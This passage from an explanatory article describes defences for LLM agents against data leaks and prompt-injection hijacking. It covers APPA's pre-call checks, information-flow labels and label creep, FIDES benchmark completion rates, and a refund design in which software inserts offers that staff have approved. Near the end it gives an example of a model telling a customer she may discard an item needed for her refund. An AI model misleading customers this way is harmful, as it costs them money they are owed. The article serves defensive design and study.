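This check has to happen before the data moves. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in one step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check of its current state would let the call through. A check after the call would be too late, because the email would already have been sent. APPA works out which restrictions would apply once the ledger was read, checks the recipient against them, and blocks the call before the tool opens the file.

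Permission checks work only if the permissions are set correctly. They would not have protected the pay guidance in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder, which had no label marking it as restricted. They also can't determine whether a reader who is allowed to see a document should receive a particular fact from it for a particular purpose, which is the question studied under contextual integrity.

### Tracking where each reply came from

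An office assistant often reads documents that belong to different people and writes to someone allowed to see only some of them. Information-flow control handles this by tracking the sources of each output instead of examining its wording. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels each piece of data with the people who may read it, passes those labels on to anything the model produces from that data, and checks them before each action.

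In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to answer his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written to him and would like to know the figures, but isn't allowed to yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, only someone who could read both may receive what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would be in both sets and the reply could go out.

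The verdict would be the same whether the assistant quoted the sales figures, translated them, hinted at them, or ignored them and wrote to Marco about lunch. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls precise tracking through a language model an open problem. For now, the software has to assume that every input may have influenced every output, so restrictions build up until they cover almost everything. For example, if the shop's assistant reads the confidential handbook to find the opening hours, it can no longer tell a customer when the shop opens.

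In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents, without using a language model. Most of their tests used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of them sensitive, and measured the share of calls that a restricted label affected. Labels spread less when agents could pass results directly to each other instead of through a coordinator, when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and when there were more agents. But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190.

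No arrangement reliably stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels. Someone has to decide, for example, that opening hours are public even though they appear in a confidential handbook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source, or asking a person to authorise the release. Either way, the operator has to judge content again, though only for the outputs the labels have blocked.

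### The cost in completed tasks

Tests of FIDES show how much work these restrictions can prevent. Costa and colleagues used 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
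| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average, with each setting weighted equally, falls from 84% without checks to 42% with them, and FIDES raises it to 50%. FIDES did poorly in travel more because the model had trouble with variables than because of the policy. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, its travel result rose from 41% to 68%.

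Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons favor the agent without checks, because in practice a person often has to approve its important actions. In their tests of agents built on o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them. The checks let agents do more work unattended because the software could show that many actions needed no approval.

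APPA comes closer to enforcing checks without reducing task completion. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent what would make the action acceptable, such as a missing step or an approval. It can also create a temporary copy of the agent to read restricted material and return only a limited kind of answer, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. Three 2026 models completed 88% to 90% of office tasks with the checks on and 90% to 92.5% without enforcement. Most of this success depended on the suggested remedies and temporary copies. GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 88% to 35% without the remedies, and to 56.5% without the copies.

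Kravchenko and colleagues created those office tasks themselves from only 20 designs, and chose them to test the kinds of recovery that APPA offers. On another benchmark, task completion with checks ranged from 64.2% to 76.7%.

These experiments mainly test whether malicious text can take control of an agent, so the drawbacks of protecting confidential data may differ. They should be smaller for the kitchen shop than for an office assistant, because a reply to Dana that draws on public policies and her own order uses only sources she is allowed to see. A leak becomes possible when the assistant also reads staff documents, and the shop can give that job to a separate assistant.

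Developers can already try the method. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework. Support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

### Letting the refund system write the offer

Source tracking does little for promises, because an unsupported refund can come entirely from material that the customer may read. But the substitution that keeps a key away from the model can also keep the wording of an offer out of its control:

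1. The model sends the order number and the customer's reason to the refund system.
2. The refund system applies the shop's policy, written as code, and returns an offer number.
3. The model writes its reply with the offer number where the offer should go.
4. Software replaces the number with a sentence that staff have approved, such as "We'll refund $89 to the card you paid with within five working days."
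5. If the customer accepts, the software carries out the stored offer.

The amounts in the message and the payment now come from the same record. The shop can use the same method for refusals, which also need careful wording where the customer has statutory rights. The method applies Glukhov and colleagues' list of approved outputs only to the few sentences that commit the shop to something. The model can still write freely about other things, such as how to descale a kettle.

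The output check also becomes simpler. No offer should appear in the model's own words, so the check can fail any such text that contains an amount, a percentage or a deadline, without deciding whether the policy supports it. It still needs a classifier or model judge to catch promises such as "you won't be out of pocket", which contain none of these and have to be recognized by their meaning.

### Limits and approvals

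Refund limits belong in the software that pays the refunds. The shop might let its refund tool pay up to $100 per order and require a manager's approval for more. The tool has to count earlier payments, or two $60 refunds on the same order would both pass. Like any other guard on a tool call, the limit doesn't stop the assistant from promising more.

Managers can also grant exceptions that the policy doesn't cover. In an APPA example, a support agent tries to issue a refund that needs a manager's approval. The software stops the call and reports what is missing. If the manager agrees, the approval works only once and only for that exact call. The agent can't change $89 to $890 afterwards or use the approval for another customer.

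People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number by letting a user vouch for a whole source. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. That may suit a to-do list, but a single-use approval is safer for a refund, where the amount and the recipient matter each time.

The manager should see the refund amount, the policy, the reason for the exception and the sentence the customer will receive. Until the manager decides, the assistant should write only that it has asked. "I've requested a refund for you" is true if the assistant has made the request, while "You'll get your refund once my manager signs it off" promises a result nobody has approved.

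### When the offer is right but the explanation is wrong

The refund system can calculate only from the facts it receives. If the customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and the model records "changed her mind", the system will apply the wrong rule even though it is working correctly. The shop can reduce this risk by having the customer choose the reason from a list and by taking the dates from its own records. Limiting the model to a list isn't enough, because it can still pick the wrong item. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise note that the fixed format for their temporary copies' answers restricts what an answer can look like but doesn't make it true.

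The model can also misdescribe a correct offer. Suppose the approved text is "We'll refund $89 once we have received the kettle." Just before it, the model writes, "Good news! You can throw the old one away." The amount is right, the manager has approved it, and the customer is allowed to read everything in the message, so every control on the refund has worked. But if she throws the kettle away, she can't return it to get the refund. Kolluri and colleagues point out that information-flow control doesn't protect against a model's inventions or misreadings.

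The correct sentence beside the wrong one may not protect the shop, just as the link to the right policy didn't protect Air Canada.

An output check can compare the model's sentences with the approved offer, which is easier than comparing them with a whole policy. The shop can also send only the approved sentence, without any text from the model. But if the customer then asks whether she has to return the kettle, the model's answer will need the same check as any other reply.
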